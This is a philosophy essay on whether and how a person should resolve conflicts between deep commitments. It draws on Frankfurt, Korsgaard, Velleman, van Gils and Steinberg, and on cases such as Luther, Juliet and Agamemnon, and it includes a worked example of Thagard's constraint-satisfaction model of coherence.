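The revolutionary could avoid abandoning any commitment by deciding to serve the revolution in every way short of killing. Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, argues that people refine their commitments like this all the time. Buss discusses ideals such as being a good enough mother, friend or citizen, which are close to deep projects because people who hold them think certain actions are required of them. These ideals start out vague and help define each other. If a woman wants to be both a good mother and a kind person, her idea of kindness will affect what she thinks a good mother should say when her son asks about his art project.

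So coherence can be a reason to change one's idea of what a commitment involves. But Buss thinks this has limits, because an ideal must have some content of its own. If the only way to save a small child's life were to call her names, take away her favourite things, lock her in a dark room and ignore her cries for help, surely you ought to do it. Buss agrees, but thinks you would still violate a requirement of kindness. Deciding that none of this is unkind in these circumstances would keep your ideals consistent, but Buss thinks it would be less accurate.

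If you added an exception to your ideal of kindness every time it conflicted with what you had most reason to do, you would end up with only the ideal of doing whatever you had most reason to do. Buss regards that ideal as a fetish too. A person with no other ideal would see her wife drowning and have to work out from a principle that this was a reason to jump in. On this view, only someone with no particular commitments could be perfectly coherent, and she would lack a substantial identity. So Buss thinks someone might reasonably keep two ideals that she knows may conflict.

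Buss assumes that coherence is good, other things being equal, but allows that it may be good only as a symptom of something else good, such as responding well to reasons. Even if we grant this, the assumption makes coherence just one good among others, so it is hard to see why coherence could justify giving up a deep commitment when a fortune could not.

Bratman's appeal to self-governance may provide an explanation. Roughly, if you intend both to stay and to leave, there is no answer to where you stand, so you are not governing yourself. A serious enough conflict between projects might have the same effect. A person can weigh money from her own point of view, but a conflict may leave her with no single point of view from which to weigh anything. This seems to be the best reason for treating conflict differently from reward. But it applies only where the conflict prevents someone from deciding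 how to act, and the captain managed to command ships and bring up a daughter for years.

### Fitting together and merely not clashing

Risberg and Fogal (2025) argue in *Coherence and Incoherence* that attitudes can avoid being incoherent without being coherent. Most of this debate assumes the opposite, and they object that this assumption doesn't distinguish attitudes that fit together from unrelated ones. Suppose a woman believes that Lima is in Peru, intends to buy a lamp and hopes her cousin passes his driving test. These attitudes do not clash, but it would be odd to say that they cohere. Risberg and Fogal base their account of both coherence and incoherence on whether attitudes support one another.

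If something similar is true of projects, then someone can end a conflict without making their life more coherent. The captain's work might support much else that he cares about, such as his friendships with his crew and the stories he tells his daughter. If he left the sea, his remaining projects might no longer clash but have little to do with each other. A reason to be coherent might then favour keeping both conflicting projects. Luther may be in the opposite position, because his theses were already weakening the support for his vow before anyone ordered him to recant.

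### The captain's explanation

Suppose an old shipmate asks the captain why he is leaving the sea, and he says only that his commitments conflict. Kolodny and Raz would think he has not yet given a reason. If he adds that he could not bear to leave his daughter in the water again, he has given one, but it is about what he might have to do to her as captain. That seems to be an object-given reason against being a captain, so he would not need an exception for conflict to act on it.

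Broome's and Worsnip's requirements don't help him either. During the wreck, they ruled out intending both to stay and to swim, but he satisfied them as soon as he chose. On Buss's view, he may count the conflict as a reason for leaving, though he could just as reasonably have stayed. Bratman's view gives him a stronger case if the conflict keeps returning. Suppose he promises his daughter every spring that he will be home for the summer, but finds every summer that he cannot leave his ship. If he can't make a plan in one role without undermining it in the other, the value of governing himself may justify giving up one of the roles, provided he is able to.

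If conflict alone can ever justify giving up a commitment, it should do so for a man who intends both to marry and to become a monk. Anyone who thinks intentions must be consistent will agree that he has to drop one of his plans. But if he breaks off the engagement and his fiancée asks why he didn't give up the monastery instead, saying that he couldn't do both doesn't answer her question.

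## Whether an agent has to resolve the conflict

The man who wants both to marry and to become a monk will have to choose. But many people hold two conflicting commitments for years, and philosophers disagree about whether there is anything wrong with that. If there is, a conflict always gives a person some reason to revise one of her commitments. Otherwise, she could face the conflict honestly and be justified in leaving both unchanged.

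Van Gils uses "Unification Ideal" for the view that people should shape their practical identities into a harmonious whole. Its defenders ask only that people try, since they admit that some cannot succeed.

### Frankfurt on wholeheartedness

Frankfurt thinks that what a person cares about shapes her will. He calls her deepest cares volitional necessities. Like Williams's practical necessities and moral incapacities, they determine what she cannot help willing and what she cannot bring herself to will. His standard example is a parent's love for her children. If her cares are in harmony, her will is undivided, and he calls her wholehearted. If they conflict, she herself is divided, whereas someone who resists a craving she rejects is only struggling with something outside her. Frankfurt thinks that a divided will either paralyses a person or operates without her participation, and he calls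 ambivalence a "disease of the will".

On Frankfurt's view, as Velleman (2020) explains in *Self to Self*, a wholehearted person can still have contrary desires, as long as she sides decisively with one and treats the other as an outlaw. A man who sides with sobriety may want whiskey every evening for the rest of his life and still be wholehearted. Luther could likewise have sided with his theses and stopped counting obedience as part of who he was, while still wanting to obey.

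Van Gils finds two reasons for unity in Frankfurt's work: a person can do only one thing at a time, and she can be satisfied with who she is only if her will is unified. But Frankfurt allows that being drawn in several directions at once is sometimes reasonable, even if it is never desirable for its own sake. He advises people who cannot overcome their ambivalence to "hang on to" their sense of humor.

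### Korsgaard on being one agent

Korsgaard's argument for unity starts from what makes a movement an action. If a doctor taps your knee and your leg kicks, the kick happens in you, but you don't do it. Korsgaard thinks something similar is true when a person's strongest impulse takes over. An action is the person's own only if she as a whole is its author, not just her strongest impulse. On this view, a badly divided person may hardly be acting at all, even if she is very busy. People therefore have to make themselves into unified agents, which for Korsgaard includes uniting their practical identities "into a coherent whole."

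One objection is that an agent could be unified in this sense even if her projects were not. Korsgaard, following Plato, compares a person to a city. Suppose some members of a city's council want a new harbour and others want a theatre. If they all accept the result of a vote, the city can decide to build the harbour even though many councillors still want the theatre. Likewise, a person who has a way of reaching decisions can make a decision her own while remaining devoted to both projects.

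Van Gils similarly distinguishes the unity of someone's capacities as an agent from the unity of her identities, and argues that the first matters more and that pursuing the second can undermine it. For example, a lawyer who also paints might try to become just a lawyer by training herself to ignore every reason that only a painter would notice. This would make her identities more unified but make her worse at deliberating.

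### A life as a story

Alasdair MacIntyre and Marya Schechtman think of a life's unity as narrative unity. For MacIntyre, to ask what is good for me is to ask how I could best live out the unity of my life and bring it to completion. Schechtman holds that the more the elements of a person's life fit together, the better defined her identity is. On these views, the problem with a divided life is that its parts do not make sense together.

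In *Social Roles and Meaningful Lives*, Yarmel (2024) considers educators who are also researchers and activists. Having varied roles can enrich their lives, but Yarmel argues that conflicts between the roles' responsibilities can make a life less meaningful by making its narrative less coherent.

But a story can be about a conflict. A biography of the captain that left out his divided loyalties would make less sense of his life, because it could not explain why he left the sea. According to van Gils, defenders of narrative unity often say that a person can integrate such a conflict into her life's story. If they are right, narrative unity does not require her to resolve it.

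Van Gils also objects that the ideal makes it irrational to aspire to be someone very different. Luther, by his own account, was a law student when a thunderstorm frightened him into vowing to become a monk. The vow was a poor continuation of his life story up to then, but that doesn't seem to show that he was wrong to enter the monastery. Later events can make sense of earlier ones, as a defender of the ideal could reply, but Luther could not have known during the storm what those later events would be.

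### Three grounds for a requirement of coherence

In the later paper *Is Practical Deliberation Bound by a Coherency Requirement?* (2022), van Gils (writing as van Gils-Schmidt) rejects three reasons for thinking that people must unify their deepest motives.

One reason to think an agent has to resolve the conflict is Frankfurt's point that we can do only one action at a time. A parent can't put her children to bed while having drinks with colleagues across town, but it follows only that she has to decide what to do tonight. In the dissertation, van Gils returns to the parent who is torn between a department outing and her daughter's school performance, and supposes that she has already promised her daughter to be there. The promise gives her a strong reason to go, and she can act on it without deciding whether parenthood matters more to her than her career.

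Another reason is that motives come with a pressure towards coherence. This is plausible for intentions, but less so for projects, which can outlast a decision not to act on them. The dissertation sets out a version of the argument that applies to projects directly:

1. A person's actions are ways of realizing her projects.
2. It is rational to pursue a project only if she does not also undermine it.
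3. If two of her projects conflict, she undermines each by acting on the other.
4. So she is not successfully pursuing either of them.
5. So she has to unify them.

Premise 3 is the weakest. A mother who stays for drinks one Friday has not undermined her project of being a good parent, though she might if she stayed every night. So a conflict alone does not make someone's behaviour self-defeating. That also depends on how much they can neglect each project without undermining it.

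The remaining reason to resolve the conflict is that conflicting motives don't provide a usable standard for making decisions. Frankfurt says that what a person cares about, and how she ranks it by importance, determines how she should live, so without the ranking she seems to have no answer to how she should live. But she can still make many decisions with an incomplete ranking. If a woman cares about both her children and her career more than she cares about television, she knows not to spend the evening watching television, even if she doesn't know how to rank her children against her career.

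Van Gils-Schmidt proposes instead that people can act on both motives over several actions, and that doing so can be an autonomous expression of being conflicted. The mother could go home on most evenings and stay for drinks on Fridays. A defender of unity might say that she has then unified her projects by giving each its own days. *The Unity of Identity* (Zillmer 2008) treats practical unity as a matter of degree, and counts identities as unified when a person can realize their practical effects together. If a weekly timetable is enough for unity, the two sides have little to disagree about in her case. But a person can achieve this sort of unity without giving up either project.

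### The Exploration Ideal

In the dissertation, van Gils proposes an Exploration Ideal for people who are divided. A person first explores whether she has to, or wants to, understand the division as an expression of who she is, and then which ways of expressing it she is comfortable with. Suppose a surgeon is unsure whether she still wants to be one. She might find that she only needs a holiday. Or she might find that she has been both devoted to surgery and resentful of it for twenty years, and that she would hardly recognise herself without the resentment. She could then look for a way of working that leaves room for both, perhaps by operating only three days a week.

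Van Gils thinks such a person can be satisfied with who she is without being unified, and calls this state practical orientation. This answers Frankfurt's other reason for unity, since someone can be ambivalent about her work and not want to be any different.

The ideal is harder to apply to the Christian revolutionary. Van Gils wants to make it plausible that she can express both identities through her actions without ranking them. She could nurse wounded fighters and print pamphlets, and exploration might help her find such work. But if her comrades tell her to shoot a guard, she must either shoot him or refuse. If she refuses every time, her faith takes priority whenever the two conflict, whether or not she ever ranked them. If she shoots him, she cannot make up for it by acting as a pacifist the next day.

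### Agamemnon and the Rat Man

Frankfurt gives another reason to fear division: it can destroy the self. He says that Agamemnon had to betray himself at Aulis because his love for his daughter and his love for his army were equally part of his nature. Frankfurt thinks that, in a sense, the man Agamemnon had been then ceased to exist, so his story could not continue.

Velleman points out, in an essay first published in 2001, that the story does continue. Agamemnon comes home and his wife murders him, and the legend would lose much of its power if the man she murdered were not the same Agamemnon. On Velleman's view, you are the same person as someone in the past if you can remember that person's experiences from the inside, which is possible even if your motives have changed completely.

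Velleman accepts that some motives are central to how people think of themselves. He gives the example of fundamentalist Christian students who feel that a class discussion of same-sex marriage threatens their identities. If changing their minds would end their existence, they could refuse on grounds of self-preservation. But on Velleman's view, they would only lose their grasp of who they are until they formed a new conception of themselves. This justifies some resistance, but much less than a threat to their lives would.

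The same distinction applies to Steinberg's description of conflict as a crisis that threatens a person's sense of self. Losing that sense is unpleasant, and Luther might reasonably want to recover it. But he could do so by coming to think of himself as a monk with divided loyalties, so the crisis does not show that he has to give up his vow or his theses.

Velleman suspects that wholeheartedness appeals to people because they would like to be safe from their own emotions. His main evidence is Freud's case history of the Rat Man, who loved his father desperately and also hated him violently. The Rat Man would do something and then undo it, or think something and then contradict it. Freud traced these symptoms, which seem to be clear signs of ambivalence as a disease, to the patient's insistence that his hostile thoughts were foreign to him. Velleman concludes that the Rat Man was suffering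 from something like Frankfurt's cure for ambivalence, and that he should have accepted the hatred as part of himself and let it mingle with his love.

Frankfurt could reply that the Rat Man hid his hatred from himself, whereas a wholehearted person rejects a desire consciously. Velleman acknowledges the difference but doubts that conscious rejection would have been much healthier. A single case history by Freud is weak evidence for either view. The case also has limited bearing on projects, because the Rat Man's hatred was not a cause he wanted to serve. He could accept that he hated his father without doing anything about it, but Luther had to act to honour his vow.

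### Integrity without harmony

Some philosophers go further and say that a division can be part of who someone is. Van Gils counts María Lugones, an Argentine-born feminist philosopher, among them. In "Playfulness, 'World'-Travelling, and Loving Perception" (1987), Lugones described moving between social worlds and being playful in some but not in others. A difference in manner like this becomes a conflict between projects if a woman is devoted to two communities and each expects her to disown the other. For her, becoming unified might just mean giving in to the more powerful community.

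Critics say that ideals of unity have further marginalized people whose identities don't reduce to one, and that it is unfair to ask people to be unified when their social world is not. Zillmer, who defends unity, thinks a good account of it can meet the most serious of these concerns. In *Life as an Adjunct*, Droege argues from personal experience that a theory of autonomy should make room for self-conflict. Droege chose to be an adjunct professor for considered reasons and sometimes feels rotten about it, but the choice does not seem any less autonomous as a result.

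*Multiplicity Self Narrative and Akrasia* (2014) argues for the stronger claim that it can be rational to act on a judgement about what is best from the standpoint of "part of me", even when it conflicts with your judgement from the standpoint of "me". These judgements could differ if, for example, at work you tend to value your career a bit more than your family, but at home your values are somewhat different. On this view, the mother could rationally stay for drinks even if she thinks that, overall, she ought to go home. But the view may be too permissive, since an employee who takes a bribe could also say that part of him thought it best.

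Some philosophers, including von Eschenbach (2012) in *Integrity, Commitment, and a Coherent Self*, make harmony among a person's values a condition of integrity. On his view, a man who wants to be both stringently disciplined and carefree must give up at least one of these values. Keeping them in separate compartments would invite self-deception and hypocrisy. Von Eschenbach does allow people to rank their values and keep them all. His example is Williams's George, a chemist who needs to support his family and is offered a job researching biological warfare, which he opposes. If George ranks pacifism above chemistry, he can refuse the job and support his family some other way.

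But suppose there is no other job. Von Eschenbach says that George would then lack integrity whichever way he chose, though he might not be to blame. On this view, George's integrity depends on who happens to be hiring, which is hard to believe if integrity is something we admire people for.

Pianalto (2012), in *Integrity and Struggle*, avoids this result by distinguishing psychological integrity, which is inner harmony, from practical integrity, which is staying true to one's commitments in action and deliberation. A recovering addict who wants the drug every day but never takes it has practical integrity. Someone whose values conflict in ways she can never completely resolve may have it too. Pianalto adds that a person can achieve inner calm too easily, by repressing things or giving up what was worth keeping.

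This seems a better account of George, but it fits temptation more easily than a conflict between commitments. The addict can be true to his commitment every day because nothing he cares about requires him to take the drug, whereas the captain cannot be true to both of his during the wreck. Practical integrity can at most require the captain to choose honestly and not to pretend afterwards that the commitment he failed never mattered.

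### Taking turns

Van Gils and Zillmer both quote Walt Whitman's line "I am large, I contain multitudes", van Gils more sympathetically. Zillmer argues that a person with a unified identity is less likely to undermine her past projects with her present ones. For example, someone committed both to eating organic food and to being frugal faces a conflict every time she shops. If she alternates between the two commitments, she will sometimes spend money she was trying to save and sometimes eat food she was trying to avoid.

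Whether this defeats both projects depends on how often each needs to win. Let *a* be the smallest share of the clashes in which she has to favour one project in order to meet its demands, and let *b* be the same for the other. Taking turns can satisfy both only if

*a* + *b* ≤ 1.

If half of her food has to be organic and she can save enough by buying the cheaper food on 40% of her trips, then *a* + *b* = 0.9, and she can do both. The mother who goes out on Fridays is in a similar position. But the formula gives every clash equal weight, and clashes often differ in importance. A father who goes to nine school plays but misses his son's operation has not done well, even though he was there 90% of the time.

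The defenders of unity are right that alternating between projects undermines both in some other cases. Gunnarsson's FBI agent, who also values his life in the Mafia, could not alternate between arresting gangsters and helping them escape without damaging both careers. But Gunnarsson's would-be physicist and dancer could alternate without difficulty. So the objection applies mainly to conflicts that Gunnarsson would call inherent.

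It also applies to conflicts in Steinberg's sense. Luther's vow and his theses would each have to win every time, so *a* and *b* are both 1, and no way of alternating between them can satisfy both. Acting on both commitments over several actions is therefore a good solution to the weaker conflicts that most people face every week, but in a conflict between a "must" and a "cannot", the person will betray one of her projects each time.

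The agent may still be able to keep both commitments, since betraying one does not always end it. If she betrays it often, though, it will be harder for her to say she still holds it.

### When a single act settles the matter

An agent cannot always handle conflicting commitments by acting on each in turn. Zillmer describes a woman who loves Jorge and wants to marry him, but who also wants to advance a kind of feminism that is critical of heterosexual marriage. She cannot alternate between being married to him and not. But her decision settles only whether she marries Jorge, and if she does, she could still campaign for feminism for decades. She can keep both commitments because each involves much more than the choice over which they conflict.

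Agamemnon, by contrast, cannot act on both commitments at different times. Once he has sacrificed his daughter, he can grieve for her, but he can never again protect her.

Even so, it is not obvious that Agamemnon should have resolved his inner conflict before he acted. If he had first become wholehearted by no longer counting his love for his daughter as part of who he was, he would have killed her without being torn. It is hard to see this as an improvement. He had to decide what to do, but he could have decided while loving her as much as ever.

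The case for unity is stronger in emergencies, where a divided person may take too long to act. If the captain spends ten minutes wondering whether to stay with his passengers or swim to his daughter, she may drown while they wait for orders. So he has a reason to decide in advance what he will do in a wreck. But he can decide to put his passengers first and remain as devoted to his daughter as before.

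## Choosing which project to revise

Someone who cannot keep both of her commitments unchanged must still decide which one to revise. Van Gils illustrates the problem with Shakespeare's Juliet, who is both Romeo's lover and a Capulet, a member of the family his family hates. When her father orders her to marry Count Paris, her loyalty to her family requires the marriage, but her love for Romeo rules it out. If both are part of who she is, this is a conflict in Steinberg's sense.

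Juliet could end the conflict by giving up Romeo, or by no longer thinking of herself as a Capulet. Either change would unify her identities, so van Gils concludes that the ideal of unity does not settle what she should do, and that she needs "some additional principle of choice". A wide-scope requirement to be coherent would not settle it either, because she could satisfy that requirement by making either change.

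### Coherence with a person's other projects

Steinberg adds that a person in conflict should revise her projects in the way that is most coherent with the other projects she holds as part of who she is. Luther, for example, taught the Bible at the University of Wittenberg. If teaching scripture honestly was part of who he was, that project fits better with his theses than with a vow that might require him to deny them.

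This works for Luther because he has another deep project and it supports one side. It may not work for Juliet. In the play she has already married Romeo in secret, so her faith supports Romeo, because marrying Paris would be a sin. But the nurse who has looked after her since she was born tells her to marry Paris. If Juliet is as devoted to her nurse as to her faith, her other projects support different sides, and Steinberg's principle can't settle the conflict until she has some way of weighing them. It also can't settle a conflict for someone with only two deep projects, who would have no others to consult.

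Even when the principle gives a unique answer, it tends to favour older commitments. Juliet has spent all thirteen years of her life in her father's house and has known Romeo for only a few days, so most of what she cares about fits well with being a Capulet. This bias is sometimes reasonable, since leaving her family would mean losing many other things she values. But it would also count against change for almost anyone who discovers late in life that her upbringing was a mistake, unless the discovery gives her an object-given reason to change.

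### Ranking, specifying and postponing

Juliet could also revise a project without abandoning it. She could rank her identities, remaining a Capulet but putting Romeo first whenever the two clash. She would then refuse Paris but still nurse her mother through an illness. Van Gils treats ranking as the standard answer to this sort of conflict and describes two levels of it. A person may decide which identity matters more in her current situation, or reconsider how much each matters to her in general. Only the second clearly revises a project. Neither determines which identity Juliet should put first, because ranking her family above Romeo would end the conflict just as well.

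The philosopher Henry Richardson has defended another method, called specification. A person narrows a vague end by adding details, such as when, how or towards whom she will pursue it. Whatever satisfies the narrower end must also satisfy the original. Suppose Juliet's project as a Capulet is to do right by her family. She could specify this as protecting her relatives and caring for them when they are old, without letting them choose her husband. Her loyalty would then no longer require her to marry Paris.

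She could try to narrow her love for Romeo instead, so that it required only wishing him well from Paris's house. But she would hardly recognise this as the love she had before. Specification can therefore give Juliet a reason to revise one project rather than the other, if her loyalty can survive being narrowed and her love can't. Her father would say that a daughter who chooses her own husband is not loyal at all. If Juliet agrees with him about what loyalty is, she has given it up while still calling herself loyal, as Buss worried people might do with kindness.

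Juliet could also pursue one project now and the other later. The friar who marries the couple has a plan of this kind. Romeo will wait in Mantua until the friar can announce the marriage and reconcile the families, and meanwhile Juliet will live as a Capulet daughter. The plan changes only the timing of each project, but it fails if either requires urgent action in the meantime, as happens when her father sets her wedding to Paris for that same week.

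Pursuing the projects one after the other may help more for the man who wants both to marry and to become a monk. He could marry now and enter a monastery if he outlives his wife. He would have to accept that he may never become a monk, and whether he can depends on how much becoming one matters to him.

### Calculating coherence

All of these methods leave Juliet to judge for herself how well her projects fit together. The philosophers Elijah Millgram and Paul Thagard tried to make such judgements exact enough for a computer. In *Deliberative coherence* (1996), they argue that choosing the right plan often means choosing the more coherent one, and they describe a program that does so. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) gives the general definition of coherence behind this approach.

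The definition starts with a set of elements, such as goals, actions or beliefs. Two elements that fit together have a positive constraint between them, and two that resist fitting together have a negative constraint. Each constraint has a weight. The task is to divide the elements into accepted ones and rejected ones. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it accepts both elements or rejects both, and it satisfies a negative constraint if it accepts exactly one of the two. The coherence of a division is

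*W* = the sum of the weights of the constraints it satisfies,

and the most coherent division is the one with the highest *W*.

To apply this to Juliet, we treat her two identities as elements and add two values, love and family loyalty, which we hold fixed as accepted. Suppose, using invented weights, that being Romeo's lover fits love with a weight of 4, being a Capulet fits loyalty with a weight of 3, and the two identities are incompatible with a weight of 5. She has four options.

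| | Love | Loyalty | Incompatibility | *W* | *W* if the incompatibility weighs only 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep only Romeo** | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| **Keep only the Capulets** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| **Keep both** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| **Keep neither** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Juliet should give up being a Capulet if the incompatibility has weight 5, but keep both identities if it has weight 2. For a weight of *x*, the four totals are 4 + *x*, 3 + *x*, 7 and 0, so keeping both is best whenever *x* is less than 3. Frankfurt, who thinks ambivalence is a disease of the will, would presumably make *x* large, and van Gils would make it smaller. The definition of coherence allows either choice of weight.

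Changing *x* never affects which identity Juliet should drop if she drops one, because it changes the scores of both options by the same amount. Dropping the Capulets scores one point higher than dropping Romeo because love weighs 4 and loyalty weighs 3. So in this example the conflict can give her a reason to drop one of the identities, but not a reason to drop the Capulets in particular.

### What to hold fixed

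The result also depends on having accepted both values in advance. Thagard and Verbeurgt call a coherence problem "pure" if it favours no elements at the start. If we treat Juliet's problem as pure, she can accept Romeo and love while rejecting the Capulets and loyalty, which satisfies every constraint and scores 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. But accepting the Capulets and loyalty while rejecting Romeo and love also scores 12. The two would tie whatever the numbers, because swapping the accepted and rejected elements in any division satisfies exactly the same constraints. This gives Van Gils's claim about Juliet a formal counterpart, since coherence cannot break the tie unless something favours one side.

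Thagard and Verbeurgt also describe "discriminating" problems, in which some elements have priority but may still lose. Suppose accepting love adds 3 points and accepting loyalty adds 2. The best division then keeps Romeo and love and rejects the Capulets and loyalty, scoring 15. Keeping Romeo while still valuing loyalty scores only 14. So Juliet would do best to stop valuing the loyalty that might make her regret leaving. That might make her more coherent, but it hardly seems an improvement if loyalty was worth valuing.

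Thagard and Millgram (1995), in *Inference to the Best Plan*, give an example in which the choice of basic goals decides the outcome. Howard has an offer from Harvard and doesn't know whether to accept it. The program recommends that he move when it treats three of his goals as desirable in themselves (increasing scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own). When Thagard and Millgram add his and his family's comfort to these basic goals, it recommends that he stay.

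In their theory, some goals have priority for reasons other than coherence, such as biological need or upbringing. The theory can use these priorities but does not justify them. Yet they are most of what Juliet is trying to decide, because she wants to know how much her family should matter to her.

### Limits of the calculation

Juliet had only two identities to accept or reject, so every option was easy to check. With a hundred elements, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide them into accepted and rejected, which is more than 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the best division belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists know no efficient general method, and most doubt that one exists. There are good approximate methods, including one that always reaches at least 87.8% of the best possible score. But Juliet's second-best option, returning to her father, scored 8 out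 of 9, or 88.9%, so a method with that guarantee could still select it.

The simplest method is to consider the elements one at a time and accept or reject each, whichever adds more weight. Suppose Juliet starts with her family. Accepting the Capulets adds 3 and rejecting them adds nothing yet, so she accepts them. Next, accepting Romeo would add 4 and rejecting him would add 5, so she rejects him and ends with 8 points. If she had started with Romeo, she would have kept him and ended with 9. Thagard and Verbeurgt don't recommend this method, but they suggest that it may partly describe how people with limited attention and memory reason. If so, a person might keep a commitment mainly because she happened to think of it first.

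In *How to Make Decisions*, Thagard (2001) thinks that the weights people write down may not reflect what they really care about, and that an emotional reaction can reveal this. He once knew someone who made decisions by flipping a coin. When it came up heads, she noted how she felt about the option she had assigned to heads and used that feeling to help her choose. But Thagard warns that a craving can overwhelm a person's other desires. Juliet, who fell in love at a party this week, might be dismayed if the coin came up for her family and still be wrong about what matters most to her.

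A more basic problem for Steinberg is that the calculation lets a large enough reward justify giving up any commitment. Suppose Juliet's father offers her jewels if she remains a Capulet, and we add them as another accepted value with a weight of 2. Keeping only the Capulets now scores 10, while keeping only Romeo scores 9. The definition of coherence doesn't distinguish a reward from a project, so Steinberg would have to exclude the jewels before calculating. Someone who accepts the argument against rewards can exclude them, but the calculation doesn't support that argument.

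The method helps most by suggesting a goal that would reconcile the projects. Thagard and Millgram describe an academic torn between teaching and research who decides to write a book based on a course. The book serves both goals and makes them easier to combine. The friar similarly hopes that Juliet's marriage might end the feud. If Juliet adopted peace between the families as a goal, and it fitted each identity with a weight of 3, keeping both identities would score 13, against 12 for keeping only Romeo, even though the incompatibility would still weigh 5. But Thagard and Millgram's program doesn't explain how people come up with such goals, and this one is only worth adopting if peace is possible.

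### Creating a reason by committing oneself

Sometimes a person has weighed everything she can and still finds neither project more worth keeping. The two may be equally good, or they may be incommensurate, which in one common philosophical use means that neither is better and they are not equally good either. A small house near work and a large one further away may be incommensurate in this sense.

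The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks a person can create a reason by committing herself. Elson explains in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* that, on Chang's view, commitments can do this only among the options left open by our given reasons, which don't depend on our will. So nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. But if the given reasons leave Juliet free to choose Romeo or her family, committing herself to Romeo could give her more reason to choose him.

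Chang begins with the fact that people keep deliberating about important choices after concluding that neither option is better. House hunters in this position don't usually roll a die. Chang suggests that if it is rational for them to keep thinking, the best explanation is that deliberation can create reasons as well as reveal them.

Elson replies that further thought has other benefits. He kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding what seemed to be the best one, and eventually bought that policy with more confidence. He also points out that it would be silly to go on deliberating about two bunches of bananas, one bigger and one in better condition, even if neither is better overall. So whether to keep thinking depends on the benefits and drawbacks of doing so, and we don't need to suppose that thinking more creates reasons.

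On Elson's own view, it is indeterminate which option is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is tall. Either choice is then acceptable, because no critic can truly say that the person ought to have chosen the other. Elson also considers what follows if all reasons come from desires. Juliet could then have a therapist strengthen either her desire for Romeo or her attachment to her family. She would not be entitled to do this if one option were clearly better and the treatment made her less likely to choose it. This is a limited defence of working on oneself to end a conflict, but Juliet would still have to decide which desire to strengthen.

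Chang's view seems to fit someone with few commitments better than it fits Juliet. Each of her projects makes a demand that the other forbids, so her reasons haven't run out. If those demands count among the reasons that limit what she can commit to, they rule out both choices. Chang could set them aside and consider only the reasons Juliet has apart from her commitments, but then we would also need to know how much weight those commitments add.

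### The weight of existing commitments

*The Normative Significance of Self* (Dorsey 2016) discusses this using a version of Sartre's student named Jean-Paul. After long deliberation, Jean-Paul privately commits himself to staying with his mother. All the considerations for and against staying are unchanged, but he now seems to have more reason to stay.

Dorsey argues that a promise can't fully explain this, since Jean-Paul has told nobody. Leaving wouldn't disappoint his mother's expectations either, because she is a cynic who expects him to go. He may be no happier at home and may not even prefer to be there. He presumably intends to stay, but people form strong intentions even about trivial things, such as seeing the first showing of a film. This commitment seems to matter more because it has changed who he is.

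Dorsey doubts that such commitments create reasons. In Chang's example, committing to a person called Harry makes his interests reasons for you to act. Dorsey replies that Harry's interests were already reasons for anyone to act. Even a stranger who picked his name out of the phone book would have some reason to do him a good turn. Dorsey concludes that a commitment strengthens reasons that already exist.

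In one simple model, committing to a project multiplies the strength of the prior reasons for it, *r*, by a factor *m* greater than 1. If a project is worthless, *r* is 0 and committing to it adds nothing. If Juliet is equally committed to Romeo and to her family, *m* is the same for both, so it makes neither side stronger relative to the other. Existing commitments can therefore explain why her choice is so hard without helping her to make it. They help only if she is more committed to one side or, like Jean-Paul, has committed to only one.

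### Whether the choice is arbitrary

On Chang's view, Juliet creates a reason by committing to Romeo, so that reason can't be why she commits to him rather than to her family. Her choice is arbitrary in that respect, although she already had good reasons to choose him. Dorsey's view doesn't remove this arbitrariness. Even if nothing favoured either side and Jean-Paul chose by tossing a coin, his commitment could still strengthen his reasons to stay the next morning.

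This is less strange than it sounds. Parents who can't decide whether to name their son Thomas or Edward may simply pick Thomas, and a year later they have an excellent reason to keep calling him that. But by then the facts have changed, because the boy answers to Thomas. Elson accepts that people can create reasons by changing the facts, as they do when they make promises, but he doubts that they can create them by will alone. If Juliet leaves with Romeo and he comes to depend on her, she will have new reasons to stay with him whether or not Chang is right.

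Even if someone chooses arbitrarily between two projects, keeping the one she chose need not be arbitrary. The man who breaks off his engagement to become a monk could tell his fiancée that he had good reasons for either life and that neither was better. That would explain why choosing the monastery wasn't a mistake, but he may have no further reason to give if she asks why he didn't choose her.

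## Threats, and offers that serve a commitment

Most of the conflicts so far came from bad luck, such as a shipwreck, or from the projects themselves. But one person can also create a conflict for another on purpose. In one of Steinberg's examples, the Emperor threatens to torture Luther's family unless Luther retracts his theses. Many people would think Luther right to retract. Yet the threat has no more bearing on whether indulgences are legitimate than the offer of a fortune would. If the threat can justify retracting, we need to explain why the offer cannot.

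### Coercion and character

Williams allowed that a terrible enough threat could justify someone in doing what he would otherwise be morally incapable of. On Steinberg's reading, Williams thought that a person who gives in to such a threat does something he rejects, and that his action comes from outside his moral life and so is no longer a matter of his character. A man may therefore have been morally incapable of recanting even if he recants to save his family, but not if he recants for money.

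Luther's character clearly plays no part in his recantation if soldiers grip his hand and drag the pen across the page. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls this physical coercion, and contrasts it with volitional coercion, which arranges a person's situation so that he must do something to avoid a harm. The threat to Luther's family is volitional. *Claiming responsibility for actions under duress* argues that coercion by threat, unlike physical coercion, needs the victim to take part by deliberating, and so does not cancel his responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* attributes similar views to Aquinas, who thought that acting from fear of violence does not make an act involuntary, and to Hobbes, who thought that agreements made out of fear are valid. The threat works only because Luther loves his family, so it is odd to say that his character plays no part in the recantation.

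Frankfurt held that a coercive threat arouses a desire so powerful that it moves the victim whether or not he thinks it reasonable to act on it. That would explain why we can learn little about Luther's convictions from the recantation. But a man moved by such a desire would recant even if he thought it unjustified, so Frankfurt's account could excuse Luther without showing whether he was justified. Elinor Mason, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that coercion alienates the victim from her action. This is true of many victims, but a father who signs a paper to save his children may hate the man who forced him to sign and still consider signing his most fatherly act.

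### Threats as conflicts

Steinberg also has a simpler explanation, on which threats are one more source of conflict. A threat can justify revising a project when it sets one deep commitment against another. Luther's commitment to protecting his family makes recanting necessary, and his commitment to his theses makes it impossible, which fits Steinberg's definition of a conflict. The threat would be less likely to succeed if Luther did not count caring for his family as part of who he is.

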